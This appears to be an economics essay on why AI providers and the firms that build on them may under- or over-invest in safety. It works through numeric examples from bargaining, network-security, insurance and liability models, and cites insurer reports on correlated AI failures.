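A firm's duty to make its product safe can weaken its AI provider's incentive to invest in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider of general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it. They first agree how to divide the revenue, then the provider brings the model to some level of safety and the specialist raises it further. Revenue grows with the final level of safety, while each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

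Suppose they divide the revenue equally and all the constants in the model are 1. Without any rule, each adds 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. A regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the two were already achieving.

| | No rule | The specialist must reach 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider adds | 0.25 | 0 |
| Specialist adds | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Final level of safety | 0.50 | 0.49 |
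| Provider's profit | 0.1875 | 0.2450 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 |

The provider stops investing because the rule now obliges the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist barely makes a profit, but complying is still better than leaving the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever each company receives part of the revenue. A rule that binds both companies can leave them better off. If it requires the provider to reach 0.5 and the final product to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25.

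In Tsoy's model, a minimum level of safety for the firms' products either has no effect or increases investment, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model it can backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' use of quadratic costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

The timing of the bargain is enough to explain the difference between the two models, even with quadratic costs. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider's share of revenue is fixed before anyone invests, so the provider can leave work to the specialist without accepting a smaller share. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains after it has invested, and a firm left with more safety work will agree only to a lower fee.

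Suppose the example changes only in its payment: once the provider has invested, the specialist agrees to pay it half of the revenue that will remain after the specialist's own safety costs. The provider then adds 0.25 and the specialist 0.5, for a final level of 0.75. A rule that requires 0.74 changes neither choice. If the provider cut its contribution to 0.15, it would save 0.04 but lose about 0.054 in fees.

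The firms in Tsoy's model also aim for the same final level of safety however much the provider does, so a rule that requires less than that gives the provider no new assurance. An analyst therefore needs to know whether users can adjust their fees in response, and whether they would do the safety work anyway, before predicting that a provider will leave that work to them.

### What sharing a provider changes

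If ten firms ran separate systems with the same fault, each would have to spend 400 on a repair to avoid an expected loss of 100. None would pay, and they would be right, since ten repairs would cost 4,000 and save only 1,000. If the firms shared a provider, a single repair costing 400 would save the same 1,000, so sharing can make the repair worthwhile.

A central repair also requires no agreement among users, because the provider can make it alone. In the standard game, by contrast, at a price of 95 each airline would screen its bags only if it expected the other to do so. Users of a shared provider can no longer tip one another into protection, but a central repair does not depend on their doing so.

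A provider that serves everyone may also count losses that its users would ignore. Suppose one company supplies baggage screening to both airlines, and it alone decides whether to install the system. Screening at both airlines prevents 560 in expected losses. If screening costs 150 per airline, neither airline would buy it for itself, but the supplier would install it if it recovered more than 54% of the savings.

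But if the supplier recovers only 20%, it gains 112 and would not install screening even at 70 per airline, a price at which each airline would have bought its own. Sharing a supplier has reduced the externality between the airlines but created another between the airlines and the supplier. Losses to outsiders, such as people on the ground, still don't affect the decision unless somebody makes the airlines or the supplier pay for them.

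| | Separate systems | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a repair | Each firm's choice may depend on the others' | The provider decides alone |
| Cost of the repair | Every firm pays | The provider pays once |
| Losses that firms pass to one another | Each firm ignores what it passes on | The provider counts them as far as its fees reflect them |
| Inspection and repair | Each firm can examine and mend its own system | Users can test the model's answers but cannot mend the model |
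| Benefit of the repair | A firm keeps the whole reduction in its own risk | The provider keeps only what it can charge for |
| Prize for an attacker | One firm | All the provider's users |

The first three rows favour the shared provider and the last three count against it. Which side is stronger depends mainly on how much of the benefit the provider can recover and whether the danger comes from accidents or attacks.

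### A prize that grows with the number of users

Nagaraj and Lee prove that attacks can make a shared system more dangerous for each user as the number of users grows. Their attacker has already found the shared system more attractive than any single user and must choose how much effort to put into the attack. If K users would each suffer harm M, the attacker chooses the probability of success, p, that maximises

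λMKp − (κ/2)p²,

where λ is the value that the attacker places on harm and κ reflects the difficulty of the attack. The best choice is p = λMK/κ, up to a maximum of one. Twice as many users make the prize twice as large, so the attacker tries hard enough to double the chance of success.

In the next table, M is 1000, and the attack has a 1% chance of success when there are ten users.

| Number of users | Chance of a successful attack | Expected loss per user | Average loss per user in the worst 5% of years |
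|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10 | 200 |
| 25 | 2.5% | 25 | 500 |
| 50 | 5% | 50 | 1000 |
| 100 | 10% | 100 | 1000 |

If the fault were accidental, the last two columns would stay at 10 and 200 however many users joined. The attacker therefore creates an externality that accidents do not. The fiftieth user expects to lose 50, and by joining it adds 1 to the expected loss of each of the other 49. It isn't charged for this added risk, which is almost as large in total as the risk it bears.

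The provider also has more reason to defend itself as the number of users grows. The users' total expected loss is 100 with ten users and 10,000 with a hundred. If the provider recovers 20% of any reduction in this loss, halving the chance of a successful attack is worth 10 to it with ten users and 1,000 with a hundred.

Nagaraj and Lee's result assumes that the difficulty of the attack stays the same as users join. If the provider made its system twice as hard to attack each time the number of users doubled, the attack's chance of success would stay at 1%. The result is a good reason to doubt that a provider's old defences will be enough as it grows, but it does not show that large providers are more likely to suffer a successful attack.

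### Defences that send attackers elsewhere

Attackers can also cause firms to spend too much on protection. *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models a network in which an infection can spread and each firm buys some probability of being immune. When the infection starts at a random firm, a firm's protection helps any neighbour that the infection would have reached through that firm. When an attacker can see how well each firm is protected and choose where to strike, protection also diverts the attack to other firms.

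Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with two linked firms, for which an immunity of 63% each would be best. With the same protection costs, the firms would choose about 59% if the attack were random. If the attacker chooses his target, they choose 66% according to the paper, though solving its equations with the costs it states gives about 71%. Both figures exceed 63% because each firm is paying partly to make the other a more attractive target.

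Whether this happens depends on how easily the attacker can target particular firms and how much the firms depend on one another. If precise targeting is difficult, the attacker spreads attacks almost at random and firms underinvest as before. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) finds that firms facing a strategic attacker invest too much when they depend little on one another, because a firm's protection then does little to help its neighbours but can still divert attacks to them.

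In *The Adversarial Discount*, James Bono claims that firms overspend on private defence and underspend on shared detection. This is a conjecture, because it concerns many defenders and his formal model has only one. Within that model, Bono shows that detection keeps its value as the number of possible entry points grows if a warning at one entry point improves detection at all the others. Without such sharing, the defender's effort may be spread too thinly to matter.

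A provider that sees attacks on all its customers could supply this kind of shared detection, but the detection would help less if the attacker broke into the provider itself. Bono points out that in supply-chain attacks such as SolarWinds, the compromise passes automatically from the supplier to its customers. Shared warnings cannot stop that spread, but they can help customers limit what the attacker does next.

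Which of these results applies to user firms therefore depends on where the attack occurs. If a criminal looks for the firm with the weakest passwords, every user has a reason to be better protected than its neighbours, and users may overspend. If the criminal attacks the provider's own servers, no user can divert the attack by improving its passwords. A provider can divert it by becoming harder to attack than its competitors, so providers may overspend instead of users.

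### What insurers can and cannot correct

If a single insurer covered all ten firms in the repair example, it would save 1000 in expected claims when the provider removed the fault, so it could pay the provider 400 to do so and still gain. An insurer that covered only three of the firms would save 300, so it would not pay 400. Neither insurer could get the fault removed by offering the usual discount for clients who protect themselves, because no client can make the repair. They could offer a discount for a good fallback, but the fault would remain.

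Insurers have begun to worry about a shared AI failure because it could produce many claims at once. Chubb, an insurer, warns in a guide for risk managers that greater reliance on AI suppliers may make losses more correlated. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, gives a similar warning in a white paper called *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*. According to Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the white paper describes simultaneous losses across industries and countries, which existing methods struggle to model. The Royal Gazette reports that the white paper advises reinsurers to treat AI risks as dangers to the whole market and limit their combined exposure.

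Such a limit protects the insurer but gives it less reason to pay for prevention. Suppose the insurer of all ten firms caps its total payment for one event at 2,000. If the fault occurs, each firm recovers only 200 of its 1,000 loss. The repair now saves the insurer only 200 in expected claims, so the insurer will no longer pay 400 for it.

Many existing insurance policies are "silent" on AI, meaning they do not mention it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about which losses they cover. The article cites a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. It also reports Gallagher Re's concern that reliance on a few model providers could lead to many unexpected claims at once.

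On 9 June 2026, Gallagher Re published *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a report on the difficulty of insuring AI models that outsiders cannot freely examine. The title refers to Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos model only to a selected group. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) explains that insurers must therefore price the risk without independent scrutiny of the model. Tests of the models that outsiders can use may not solve this problem. Developers did not design these tests for insurers, and Gallagher Re believes the tests measure performance better than behaviour in real use (Mixides, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*, 2026).

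Benchmarks could also make joint failures more likely. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, warned that models may become more alike if developers all try to raise their scores on a narrow set of tests. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports his warning and an estimate that an outage at a large technology provider in November 2025 caused losses of $5 billion to $15 billion. That range is wide even though the outage was obvious, and a silent failure would be even harder to price.

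These documents are better evidence of what worries insurers than of how they behave. Gallagher Re sells advice on the problems it describes, and its recommendation that reinsurers set limits does not show that they have. The documents are still relevant to the standard game's fifth prediction, that insurance and liability fail to correct underinvestment when nobody can trace a loss. Chubb's guide partly supports this prediction, since Chubb expects complicated evidence to make claims more expensive to defend. But the insurers' other main difficulties, simultaneous claims and models they cannot evaluate, would remain even if everybody knew which provider had caused a loss. Insurance may therefore fail to correct underinvestment even when losses can be traced.

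### When liability changes the provider's choice

Liability can give the provider a reason to pay for the repair where insurance does not, if the contract allows it. Suppose the ten firms pay a fixed fee for the next year and the provider must compensate them in full for the fault. The repair saves the provider 1000 in expected compensation, so it will spend the 400 it costs. If the contract limits compensation to 200 per firm, the repair saves the provider only 200, and it will decline. Gallagher Re's white paper advises firms that use AI to check their suppliers' contracts for such limits.

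Liability has less effect if the parties renegotiate the fee after the provider has decided whether to make the repair. Tsoy shows that, in this case, moving an existing liability from the firms to the provider leaves safety investment unchanged. The provider charges more to cover the compensation it expects to pay, and the parties divide the remaining gain as before. In the example, the provider would still receive 20% of the benefit and still refuse to make the repair.

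In Tsoy's model, adding liability for harm that neither side previously had to pay for increases investment if safety work can prevent most of that harm. Otherwise, the new costs mainly reduce everyone's profits and leave less reason to invest in the product at all.

Removing a contract's limit of 200 per firm would not help with silent failures if the firms could prove only one fault in five, because the repair would still save the provider only 200.
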